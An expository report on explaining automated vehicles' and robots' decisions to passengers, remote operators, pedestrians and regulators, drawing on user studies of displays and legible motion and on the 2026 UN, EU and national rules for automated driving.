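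A car can give seven seconds' notice of a change of route, but not of braking in the shared scene. Seven seconds before it braked, it would have been 100 m from the crossing point, and its forecast covers only 4 seconds. If the car held its speed for even a one-second spoken announcement, it would then need to brake at 2.5 m/s² instead of 2.0 to stop for the pedestrian. It should therefore start braking and show the message at the same moment.

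Explanations could also appear all the time or only when something unusual happens. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested both options with passengers in real vehicles, using mixed-reality graphics. The displays showed what the car had detected, what it was attending to, or both, either constantly or only in risky moments. Showing detections improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental load, even though it gave no reasons for the car's actions. The researchers concluded that an estimate of traffic risk could be used to decide when to show an explanation, especially for passengers who feel overwhelmed.

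The result fits the 2022 video study, where predictions, rather than detections, caused most of the problems. Another weakness of attention displays is that a network can attend to a pedestrian only to locate the edge of the road.

Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, propose tracking the driver's eyes as well. If a car slows for a pedestrian, an explanation is redundant and may only add load when the driver has already looked at the pedestrian, but it could be critical for safety when the driver has not noticed them. This is a sensible idea, but they have not yet tested the full system. Eye tracking also can't show whether a driver who has looked at the pedestrian knows that the car has detected the pedestrian too. That would be a reason to keep a simple outline on the screen and use words only when the driver seems to have missed something.

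The evidence so far favours a layered display. Outlines of detected people and the car's planned path could stay on, while a prediction would appear only when it changed the plan, as in the shared scene. Keeping the outlines on would let people notice when a pedestrian has none, which a display that appeared only when the car reacted would not reveal.

### Trust that matches reliability

Some early passengers in Uber's self-driving cars had a screen that showed hazards in orange and red and safe areas in blue. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) calls it a "pacifier" screen, meant for anxious riders. A screen with that purpose succeeds if it calms passengers, even when they have good reason to worry.

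Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. Suppose one car fails to predict 1 in 1,000 crossing pedestrians and another fails to predict 1 in 100. A display that raises trust in both cars equally makes people more comfortable but no better at judging which car is more reliable. A display that improves calibration would raise trust in the first car relative to the second, and might lower trust overall.

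Most of the experiments above can't detect this, because they tested only one level of reliability. Colley and colleagues acknowledge this and call for comparisons between systems of different capability. Without such comparisons, a change in trust is hard to interpret. The 2022 overlays lowered people's opinion of the car, which the researchers took as a sign that viewers without overlays trusted it too much. They may be right, but the overlays' clutter and flicker could have lowered opinions of even an excellent car.

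*A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) varied how many mistakes the explanations exposed. Thirty-nine people took three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes each, with spoken explanations. On one ride the explanations were vague, using "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a car. On the other two they were specific, with a few wrong on one ride and half wrong on the other. For example, the voice called a car a van, or said that a green traffic light was switched off. The mistakes did not affect how the car drove.

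| Explanations | Visibly wrong | Felt safe (1–7) | Felt anxious (1–7) | Felt like taking over (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Specific | 1 of 22 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Specific | 12 of 24 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

People did not feel safer with vague explanations than with specific ones that were nearly always right. Anxiety rose only when half the explanations were wrong. On that ride, people felt a significantly stronger urge to take over than on the ride with vague explanations, but not a significantly stronger one than on the ride with a single mistake.

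Omeiza and colleagues ask whether passengers are better off without detailed explanations that reveal the car's mistakes, since the mistakes were harmless, but a passenger can't know that they were. In Tempe, Uber's software forecast the woman's path badly because it kept changing how it classified her, so it is reasonable for a passenger to become nervous when a car mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist. Vague explanations would have sounded the same whether the car misidentified one object in 20 or one in two, so they can't help anyone judge how much to trust it.

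The same problem arises when designers tidy up a display. Jansen and colleagues call for more stable graphics, which a designer could easily provide by holding each label on the screen for a second or two. On a safety driver's screen in Tempe, that might have hidden the alternating labels. It would be safer to smooth only the passenger's screen, or to make the detections themselves more stable.

Explanations can also raise trust without improving understanding. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones. In *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021), 20 people tried four display designs in virtual reality. All four raised trust and perceived safety compared with no display, with hardly any difference between them. This suggests that people may have been reassured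 by simply having a display rather than by what each design conveyed.

Drivers can perform better even when they trust the automation less. Colley and colleagues describe an earlier study in which bars showed drivers how certain the automation was. Those drivers trusted the automation less but took over from it more quickly, so a company that measured only trust would have rejected the bars.

Better experiments would pause the ride and ask people what the car will do next, similar to what one of the CW-Net studies did. They would also include some rides where the car is about to make a mistake. A good display would help people intervene on those rides and leave the car alone on the others.

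### What a remote operator has to decide

A remote operator can't help in the first 3 seconds of the shared scene, because the car would have stopped or passed the crossing point before anyone could look at the video and send an instruction. The operator can help later, for example if the car stops short of the crossing point, the pedestrian stays at the kerb without making their intention clear, and after 20 seconds the car sends a request to creep past at 2 m/s.

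The operator may have been looking at another car's cameras a moment earlier, and has perhaps 5 seconds before the drivers behind lose patience. A useful screen for this decision would contain:

- live video from the front and sides, with its delay shown
- outlines of everything the car has detected, which the operator can switch off
- the path and speed that the car proposes
- the pedestrian's possible movements, with "crosses" still at 0.30
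- what the car will do if the pedestrian steps out. At 2 m/s it can stop within 1 m by braking at 2 m/s².

The last item probably matters most. If a forecast covers 4 seconds, the video arrives half a second late and the operator takes 5 seconds to decide, the forecast expires before the answer reaches the car. It therefore makes more sense for the operator to approve a plan, such as passing slowly while remaining ready to stop, than to approve the forecast, and the car has to keep checking for itself whether the pedestrian has moved. If the screen showed only "Pedestrian waiting. Proceed?", an operator might think that clicking "yes" meant confirming that the pedestrian would keep waiting.

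Remote operators need video because the car may request help when its software has interpreted the scene incorrectly. After the San Francisco crash, an operator who received only the software's false record of a side impact would have had little reason to object to the car pulling over. A diagram of tracked objects would have left out the woman's legs, but video from the side camera would have given an operator a chance of noticing her.

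In the closest experiment above, Du and colleagues had the car ask its occupant for permission, with questions such as "Vehicle with hazard lights ahead, slow down?" People rated this car less intelligent than one that announced its action and went ahead, but when they ranked the four rides by trust, it did about as well as the car that explained beforehand. Mental load was not significantly higher. A remote operator has a harder job than those participants, who sat in the simulated car and had been watching the road all along.

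Training may not protect operators from trusting the screen too much. MIT Technology Review describes a study in which 11 AI professionals at Microsoft used popular tools for explaining a model. They often misread the charts and became overconfident, even when the researchers had altered the explanations to make no sense. A survey of about 200 other machine-learning professionals found similar confusion, although both groups were working at desks with no traffic waiting on them.

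A company could check its operators in the same way, by occasionally inserting a recorded scene in which the car's proposal is wrong. If operators approve wrong proposals as readily as correct ones, their approval adds nothing to safety. The company could then repeat the test but hide the car's proposal until the operator has looked at the video, to see whether operators catch more mistakes.

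## How can people outside learn what the machine expects and intends?

The pedestrian at the kerb in the shared scene has less than 3 seconds to judge whether the car will stop. Passengers can look up what the colours on a screen mean and remote operators can train, but a pedestrian has to cope with whatever signals the next car uses. Several pedestrians with different plans may also be watching the same car. The car's movement is the only signal that everybody already knows how to read.

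### Moving so that people can tell what comes next

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of a robot's movement. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly and confidently infer it. These properties can conflict when, for example, a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand close together. A straight reach is predictable, but for much of it an observer can't tell which cup the arm will take. If the arm swings wide, away from the other cup, the motion is less predictable but the goal is clear almost at once.

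A longer account by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, gives the probability that an observer assigns to goal $G$ after watching the robot until time $t$. The formula is essentially the one that the IGP2 planner uses to guess other drivers' goals, in which a goal becomes less likely the more extra cost the observed motion adds on the way to it. Here the robot applies it to itself, to work out what other people will guess. It then looks for the path that maximises

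$$\frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \text{motion until } t)\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt},$$

where $G^*$ is its true goal and $T$ is the length of the movement. The factor $T-t$ gives more weight to the early part, when a clear signal is most useful.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested this on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot or a human reaching for one of two objects. In one part of the experiment, viewers stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and correctness, legible motion averaged 6.75 and predictable motion 5.73, a statistically significant but small difference. Random guessing would have scored about 2.5. In a second experiment, exaggerating the motion with wider swings stopped helping beyond a certain point. In a follow-up, viewers of the widest swing were more inclined to believe that the robot was heading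 for neither object.

A car can make its intention legible by braking early. Suppose the pedestrian in the shared scene initially considers the car's two possible goals, stopping and driving past, equally likely. The table measures cost as discomfort, as in the first section, and multiplies the extra cost by an invented factor of one half before using it in the formula.

| Car's action in the next second | Extra cost if it means to stop | Extra cost if it means to drive past | Inferred probability that it will stop |
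|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 10 m/s | 8.9 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 0.1 | 8.0 | 0.98 |

The planner's gentle braking leaves the pedestrian largely unsure what the car will do, and the planner is in fact keeping both options open until the pedestrian's intention is clear. The pedestrian may also be waiting for the car to make its intention clear, so the two could easily end up in a standoff. Braking at 2 m/s² would make the car's intention clear, but it would raise the weighted discomfort from 7.0 to 10.5, so a planner that minimises only discomfort would never brake harder just to be understood.

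The choice of what to make legible also matters. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) reports an experiment in which 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway while a slow wheeled robot came the other way. In different trials, the robot moved normally, made its destination legible, or made its passing side legible. For each encounter, the researchers measured how long before the closest point the person and robot were on course to pass at least 0.8 m apart.

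| What the robot's motion signalled | Seconds before the closest point | Competence rating (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 | 4.62 |
| A passing side picked at random | 1.22 | 5.05 |
| A passing side adapted to the person (two versions) | 1.16 and 1.63 | 5.66 and 5.75 |

Signalling the destination was useless because a robot in a hallway is obviously going to the other end. A person walking towards it needs to know how it will get past them. But the times don't prove that people understood the robot sooner, since a robot that moves aside early increases the gap by itself. People gave similar answers for all versions when asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going. In a second study, with 45 people who were distracted while walking, Goyal and colleagues found that legible motion still helped people walk smoothly, although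 the ratings did not consistently show it.

### Lights, words and symbols

An external display could help when a car's motion is ambiguous. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) reports that such displays make a car's intention to give way easier to understand, particularly when the car is slow or its intention is hard to see. The intention is probably hard to see when a car brakes gently, for example from 10 to 9 m/s.

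| Signal | Example | What it leaves open in the shared scene |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A light that shows software is driving | Whether the car will stop |
| Intention | "Braking" | Whether it will stop completely, and for whom |
| Detection | A light pattern that responds to a nearby person | Whether it will give way to that person |
| Instruction | "Walk" | Whether another vehicle is coming |

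People generally like these displays. In *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality study of pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, average trust was 3.72 with a display and 2.97 without one. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), 8.50% of respondents would have crossed immediately in front of a fully self-driving car with a display, compared with 0.65% without one, and about 80% felt safer with the display.

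Detection signals have had less attention, but they may help people who are not looking. *Designing Interactions With Shared AVs in Complex Urban Mobility Scenarios* (2024) describes a virtual ride-hailing car that used a light pattern to show it had detected other pedestrians. Ten participants recalled the pattern and thought it was important because an inattentive pedestrian was close to the car.

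### When the display is wrong, or meant for someone else

Crossing sooner helps people only if the car stops. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) had 60 people cross a simulated road in front of an approaching car 50 times. At first, a bright band of light around the car came on only when the car was giving way, although the car sometimes gave way without the light. After 18 encounters in which the light had been right, the light came on but the car kept going at 48 km/h. The researchers excluded seven people who had often walked in front of cars that were not stopping, and 35% of the rest walked onto the road that time.

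Trust fell to about 2 out of 10 in that trial but recovered almost immediately. For some participants, the light had always come on a second before the car braked, and for the others a second after. The early light made people cross sooner but did not significantly change how many walked out the first time the light was wrong. A later light still seems safer, because a pedestrian can check it against the car's movement.

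A display that works correctly can still mislead someone. If two people are waiting and the car stops for one of them, both see its display. *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports a 2021 test of four displays with two pedestrians. Messages that didn't specify a recipient made participants more willing to cross even when the car was stopping for the other person.

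People also make the opposite mistake of not realizing that a signal is meant for them. Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2024), in *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, reviewed 54 papers and found that uncertainty about the intended recipient was the most common concern, raised in 30 of them. In one study they cite, most participants noticed a vehicle's light signal but did not assume it was for them, even though nobody else was there.

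When there are two lanes, a message on one car can mislead pedestrians about the other car. In the virtual-reality experiment in *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), 45 people crossed in front of two cars, one in each lane. In the most misleading arrangement, the car in the far lane gave way and displayed a message, while the car in the near lane had no display and did not stop. An instruction such as "Walk" on the far car misled 53.3% of participants, while a description of the car's state, such as "Braking", misled 11.1%.

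"Misled" here means that a person spent unusually little time looking at the near car and waiting before they crossed. It doesn't mean that the car hit them, though misled people did have more near misses. The participants should have been harder to fool than most people, since 35 of the 45 worked or did research in transport.

Instructions sometimes misled fewer people than descriptions of what the car was doing. When both cars had displays but only the near car gave way, "Braking" on the near car misled about 30% of people, while "Walk" misled only 4.4%. Ye and colleagues also found that participants rated instructions as more useful and satisfying. People waited an average of 11.7 seconds before crossing when there were no displays and 15.0 seconds when the cars in both lanes showed "Braking" or "Driving", so extra information can also slow people down.

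### Why announcing a forecast is risky

None of these displays shows what the car expects the pedestrian to do. In the shared scene, the forecast gives "stays" a probability of 0.60, so a designer might add the message "I expect you to wait". But the pedestrian can read this message and react to it.

Let $g(q)$ be the probability that people cross after a display has shown them the forecast $q$. The forecast on display is accurate only if

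$$g(q) = q.$$

Suppose people take a high number as a sign that the car is ready to stop, so that $g(q) = 0.10 + 0.8q$. Displaying 0.30 would then raise the true probability of crossing to 0.34. If the car kept correcting the display, the number would climb towards 0.50, even if nothing else in the street changed.

The message "I expect you to wait" would probably have the opposite effect. Suppose four in five pedestrians read it, and their probability of crossing falls from 0.30 to 0.05. The average is then 0.10, well below the 0.24 at which the planner starts to brake, so the car holds its speed. But the fifth pedestrian, who may be blind, very young or looking at a phone, still has a 0.30 probability of crossing, and the car no longer slows down for them.

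The company might not notice the problem, because predictions of "stays" would come true more often and the forecaster would appear to have improved. To detect it, an engineer would have to compare streets where the message was on with similar streets where it was off. The forecaster would also need new training data, because its existing data came from people who had never seen such a message.

Pedestrians could also easily read the message as an order. At a crosswalk where they have priority, following it would mean giving that priority up. Tran and colleagues report that design guidance, including the technical report ISO/TR 23049:2018, is moving away from advice and instructions because of concerns about safety and liability. A car can't guarantee what the traffic around it will do, and people who follow its instructions may stop checking for themselves.

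The passenger's message, "Slowing in case this person crosses", would be a poor choice for the outside of the car because it could invite the pedestrian to cross. "Slowing" on its own is true whatever the pedestrian does, and it doesn't imply that the car will stop, which the planner hasn't yet determined.

### Drawing the path on the ground

In shared spaces such as campuses and squares, where people and machines mix without lanes, signals for "stopping" and "going" leave out most of what people need to know. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (Yue, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a projection that draws a small vehicle's planned path on the ground up to three seconds ahead, which is about 8 m at the vehicle's top speed of 10 km/h. Eighteen people walked among simulated vehicles in virtual reality. When several vehicles were around, the projection raised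 perceived safety and trust and lowered mental workload.

When several projections were visible, seven participants still had trouble telling when a vehicle was slowing or stopping. Eight felt that pedestrians should have priority and that the projected paths invaded their space, while others were happy to give way as a courtesy. A projected path can look like a claim to the ground it covers as well as a neutral description of a plan. The study measured opinions rather than near misses, and the vehicles responded only to how far away people were, without predicting their movements.

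A projection also works best when there is a single plan to draw. At 10 m/s, the car in the shared scene would project a path 30 m long, reaching exactly to the crossing point. After the first second, however, its planner has two possible continuations, one that stops and one that drives on. Projecting only the path that drives on would warn the pedestrian not to cross, while projecting only the path that stops would suggest that the car had committed to stopping. An accurate projection would show only the first second, which both plans share. At that speed, it would be about 10 m long and end well short of the pedestrian.

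A robot could also explain a detour aloud, for example "Passing on your left to avoid the wet floor". Six participants in the projection study suggested adding sounds for stopping. But if a person walks at 1.4 m/s towards a robot moving at 0.33 m/s, as in the hallway study, the gap between them shrinks by about 5 m during a three-second sentence. Saying only "Passing on your left" would leave more time to react, and the robot could give the reason if asked. As with a light, it can be unclear whom speech is meant for, and this problem gets worse with several machines. When two simulated cars spoke at once in an experiment that Tran and colleagues describe, some participants heard only one message or an echo.

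### What cars show now

Ordinary brake lights face backwards, so a pedestrian in front of a slowing car can't see them. Some automated cars have extra signals that show the car's status or intention. In 2023, Mercedes-Benz obtained permission in California and Nevada for turquoise lights that show when its automated system is driving. In 2024, Waymo began using its cars' roof displays to show when a car is giving way to a pedestrian.

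Manufacturers do not share a common set of symbols, so a pedestrian may have to learn several sets. The first version of the UN's international rules on automated driving does not address external displays, but the group drafting the rules has listed them for future work, according to a May 2026 document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

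## What must manufacturers be able to explain to authorities?

The UN rules that leave external displays for later already cover much of what a manufacturer must tell authorities. A company selling the car in the shared scene would have to explain how it knows the whole system is safe, but is much less likely to have to explain why the car braked for a particular pedestrian. The rules that come closest to requiring the second explanation are for robots and aircraft.

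### The rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva voted for the first worldwide rules on automated driving systems. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum adopted identical sets of rules under two treaties because countries belong to different ones. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

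UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main duties. The right-hand column applies them to the shared scene.

| Duty | What the manufacturer must have | What it could reveal about the braking |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audited processes for the system's whole life | Who chose the planner's cost weights, and who checked them |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Why the company considers gentle braking at a kerb safe enough |
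| In-service monitoring and reporting | Continuous data on how the cars perform after sale | How often they brake too late for pedestrians |
| Driving data recorder (DSSAD) | Stored data on safety-relevant events | What the car did, if the pedestrian stepped out and the car hit them |

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The law firm Sidley makes the same point about the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer therefore has to win approval partly by argument, so explanation matters more than it would under a simpler, fixed test, such as stopping short of a dummy in 100 runs out of 100.

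The argument is about the system as a whole, though. The duties that UN News lists, and those that NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) sets out for the draft, do not include explaining any single decision or forecast.

The rules require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, a proposed change to the accompanying guidance would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply that standard. This could be useful after a crash like the one in Santa Monica. Waymo's comparison with a modelled driver covered the reaction to the child but apparently not the choice of speed, and an authority could ask why the comparison started with the reaction.

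Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group have also proposed that a car must promptly tell a person why it has abandoned handing control back to them. This would be a duty to explain an individual decision, and it would be easy to meet because engineers write the rules for a handover themselves and there are only a few possible reasons to abandon one.

A written duty may also go unchecked. A British review in September 2026 found that Regulation 185 contains requirements with no instructions for assessing them, and that some of its assessment instructions cover things the regulation does not require.

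### When the rules take effect

Regulation 185 is likely to enter into force on 30 January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force when that period ends. Stopping it would take objections from 13 of the 62 members, and the June vote was unanimous. The notice is consistent with a UN official's statement to the news agency AFP that the rules would enter into force in January 2027, but not with a UN News report that they would do so in roughly a month.

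GTR 26 has no comparable date. The vote established it, but it doesn't apply on a country's roads until that country writes it into national law. NHTSA expects each member of the 1998 agreement to start that process, and a country that decides it can't adopt the rules must tell the UN why. Canada is expected to update its standards in the coming years, according to Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

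### What the recorder stores

Most new cars already have an event data recorder, but it usually saves data only after a crash severe enough to set off the airbags, so it may not record a collision with a pedestrian. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a report for the British government, Chen and Hynd (2025) explain that the DSSAD instead logs time-stamped flags that show, for example, when the ADS is in control, when it prompts a person to take over and when it detects a collision. A trigger such as a collision also makes the DSSAD save detailed measurements from before, during and after the event.

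An April 2026 correction to the draft of Regulation 185 made images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records the same change for the GTR, and *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) indicates that the data recording changes went into the regulation's final text. Seven seconds would have covered the Tempe crash from the first radar detection, 5.6 seconds before impact.

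In the shared scene, the recorder would probably save no images, because braking gently for someone who stays at the kerb is not a safety event. If the pedestrian stepped out and the car hit them, an investigator would have footage showing how long the pedestrian had stood at the kerb and which way they were facing.

Chen and Hynd write that the detailed data should answer questions such as "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?" Neither question covers why the ADS responded as it did. They describe data such as the operator's inputs, conditions around the car and the health of the system, but don't mention predicted paths. On the IEEE draft's scale for investigators, such a recorder reaches about level 3, which covers decisions but not the reasons for them.

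Recording forecasts would add very little to the burden on manufacturers, which the researchers tried to keep low. Suppose a car tracks 50 road users and predicts three modes for each, with a probability and eight future positions per mode. Each forecast would contain 2,550 numbers and take up about 10 kilobytes. Ten forecasts a second for 14 seconds would take up 1.4 megabytes, less than many phone photos. With those numbers, an investigator could see whether the software had given the "crosses" mode a probability of 0.30 or 0.03.

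### What the EU asks for

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's own approval rules for driverless vehicles. A manufacturer applying for approval must fill in a long information document, and several entries concern how the system makes decisions. The examples below are invented.

| Entry | What a manufacturer might write for the car in the shared scene |
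|---|---|
| Outline of the software architecture | A diagram in which tracking feeds the forecaster and the forecaster feeds the planner |
| Means by which the system's logic is determined | The training data for the forecaster; the costs and hard limits in the planner |
| Conditions for a request to a remote operator | Stopped for 20 seconds with the pedestrian's intention unclear |
| Interaction with people in the vehicle | The message "Slowing in case this person crosses" |
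| Choice of test scenarios | A pedestrian who stays, one who steps out late, and a camera that fails |

Under the second entry, a company has to describe how it arrived at the logic, rather than explain the logic itself. For hand-written software, the difference hardly matters. In Tempe, the description would have included the rule that discarded a person's tracking history, and an alert assessor might have spotted the danger. For a neural forecaster, a company can truthfully describe the training recordings and the error that training minimised, but the assessor still won't know what makes the forecaster raise "crosses" to 0.30.

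The EU's requirements for passenger information and controls are also modest. Vehicles must give passengers adequate information about safe operation and hazards, a way to call the remote operator if there is one, and a way to ask the vehicle to stop. A vehicle could meet these requirements without ever telling passengers why it braked.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026. The EU had limited each driverless design to 1,500 registrations a year, and the amendment is a step towards lifting that limit for cars that park themselves. It changed some definitions and added technical requirements and tests for parking, but did not change the existing performance requirements in Annex II.

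One of the new tests resembles a slower version of the shared scene. Something moves alongside the car's path, closer than the permitted distance, and the car must detect it and adapt its speed proportionately. This is a sensible test of behaviour, but both cars from the end of the first section could pass it. An assessor could tell the two cars apart only by rerunning the planner with a different forecast.

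The 2022 regulation does help investigators find the right version of the software for that kind of experiment. Retraining can change what a forecaster depends on, so an investigator needs the exact copy that was running. Each approved system carries an identification number for its software. But the manufacturer defines that number, so the investigator should check that it changes whenever the company retrains the network.

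### What a coded reason can tell an investigator

EU Regulation 2022/1426 also requires vehicles to record a "reason for the occurrence" with certain events. In practice, such a reason is a code from a short list, so it supplies less of what the UN recorder lacks than the phrase suggests. For example, under UN Regulation 157, an older set of rules for cars that keep themselves in lane, the recorded reason for asking the driver to take over can be a planned event, an unplanned event, a driver who is unavailable or unbuckled, a system failure, or the driver pressing a pedal.

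Suppose the pedestrian in the shared scene steps out, the car brakes too late, and it records "emergency braking, reason: collision risk". An investigator can tell that the software had detected a danger by the time the car braked, and that a passenger hadn't triggered the braking by pressing the stop button. An authority could also count these codes across a fleet and find that one design uses emergency braking twice as often as another.

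The car might have braked late because it detected the pedestrian late, because it detected them in time but put the probability of their crossing at 0.03, or because it predicted the crossing well but gave too little weight to a collision. The code would be the same in all three cases, so it wouldn't show which one occurred.

A code can also be wrong, because the software that made the mistake usually also chooses the code. In San Francisco, the code "side impact" would have correctly recorded why the Cruise car pulled over but misdescribed the crash. Investigators therefore also need the raw measurements.

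### Systems with no forecast to record

End-to-end designs may not produce a forecast that a recorder could store. Japan raised this with the UN drafting group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan's paper raises concerns that people can see little of how these systems reach decisions, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the issues, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, before drafting amendments.

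The group has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments. Its mandate requires them to be neutral about technology, so a rule written only for end-to-end systems would fit badly. A neutral rule could require every manufacturer to store enough inputs to reproduce the system's output in the seconds before a crash, and to rerun the system with changes that an investigator chooses. This rule would apply to both modular and end-to-end cars, and would address the second concern directly and the third in part.

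The Netherlands suggested a different approach the same month. Companies would run an "AI management system" covering their data, training, testing and updates, and authorities would audit the company rather than test the network. Part of the appeal is that a manufacturer could update a model without getting it approved again. This is practical for software that changes every few weeks, but risky for forecasting models, because retraining can change what a model depends on without affecting its accuracy. The audit would have to include some check for such changes in each new version.

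Another proposal would let a supplier get an ADS approved separately and sell it to several carmakers. According to the British paper on this idea, information might be withheld and legal responsibility could become unclear. A carmaker that buys a motion prediction system it cannot inspect may be unable to explain it, even if it is willing to.

### How the AI Act reaches vehicles and robots

Unlike the vehicle rules, Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must also describe, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output.

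Article 2(2) prevents this from applying directly to cars. It exempts products from nearly all of the Act if they are covered by the laws listed in Section B of Annex I, which include those on vehicle approval and aviation. The Act instead amends those laws so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules. Regulation 2022/1426 is based on one of these laws, so a future revision would have to take Article 13 into account, though that is a weaker obligation than applying it. The recitals of the March 2026 amendment don't mention the AI Act.

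Machinery, which includes many delivery and warehouse robots, was originally in Section A, where the Act's requirements apply directly. The 2026 amendments moved it to the sector-law route too. This doesn't weaken the requirements for robots much, because the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has two relevant provisions of its own.

The first requirement applies to machines whose behaviour can evolve and that work with some autonomy. Designers must take into account the principle that such a machine should communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why. A pavement robot would follow this principle if it sent its operator the message "Waiting because the cyclist may turn". The second requires data on safety-related decisions made by software to be recorded and kept for a year. The manufacturer must be able to show this data to an authority on request.

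Together, these rules come closer to requiring an explanation of a single decision than anything in the car rules above. But "operators" does not include a pedestrian in the robot's way, and unless an assessor tests the robot's explanations, the robot could give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision.

### National duties

German law requires a driverless car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van, to stop safely and propose possible manoeuvres to its "technical supervisor", the German version of a remote operator. The car must also supply data that let the supervisor assess the situation and decide whether to approve a manoeuvre. The supervisor needs this information immediately, but the law doesn't specify how much of it should be predictions. A proposal to cross the line would be a poor basis for approval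 if it didn't indicate what an oncoming cyclist was expected to do.

German law also lists the data that the vehicle's keeper must store around events such as accidents and near misses. The list includes position, speed, software status, approved manoeuvres and commands from outside the vehicle, but not predicted movements.

Britain relies more on punishment. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable for how each authorised vehicle drives, and makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false or misleading information. The penalties are heavier when the offence is connected with a death or serious injury. A company that left out of its reports that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian, as Cruise did at first, could be prosecuted under such a law.

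However, a company whose engineers have never investigated why a forecaster misses wheelchair users has no finding to withhold. The offence could even discourage such investigations unless authorities also require them. The UN duty to monitor performance would help, because the data would show a cluster of late braking and someone would have to explain it.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so authorities have no approval file to read beforehand. NHTSA relies on crash reports instead. Companies must report serious crashes involving automated driving within days, on a form that covers facts such as speed, location and damage and has room for a narrative. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked to keep collecting these reports for another three years, with streamlined requirements focused on safety-critical information. It later asked to reinstate the collection.

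When the agency looks into a crash, it can ask for much more than the standing duties described here require. It asked Cruise about the "ADS predicted path of the pedestrian", which is more specific about forecasts than any of those duties. The agency is also rewriting its voluntary guidance. The possible chapters include the safety case, remote assistance, data recording and behaviour after a crash, but none of the proposed titles mentions explanation. The public can comment until July 2027.

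China has made its requirements compulsory for manufacturers. A national standard for driving data recorders began to apply to new types in 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that a second standard, for automated driving systems, appeared on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that a Chinese delegate told the UN working group in January that the national rules build on the draft GTR but are more detailed.

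### Explanations as evidence in a safety case

A safety case can include explanations even where no rule requires them, and industry standards influence what goes into it. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, including most bad forecasts. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds problems specific to AI in road vehicles. A UN working group's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists 23 risks from AI in cars, including "blackbox behaviour" and poor documentation and traceability, and matches each one to standards that might help (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). These documents describe good practice and aren't binding by themselves.

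Suppose the manufacturer of the car in the shared scene wants to argue that the car rarely hits pedestrians who step off a kerb. It simulates 3,000 approaches without a collision. If those approaches are a fair sample of real streets, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the collision rate is below about 1 in 1,000 approaches ($-\ln 0.05 / 3000$). The weak point is the assumption that the sample is fair, and explanation can help address it.

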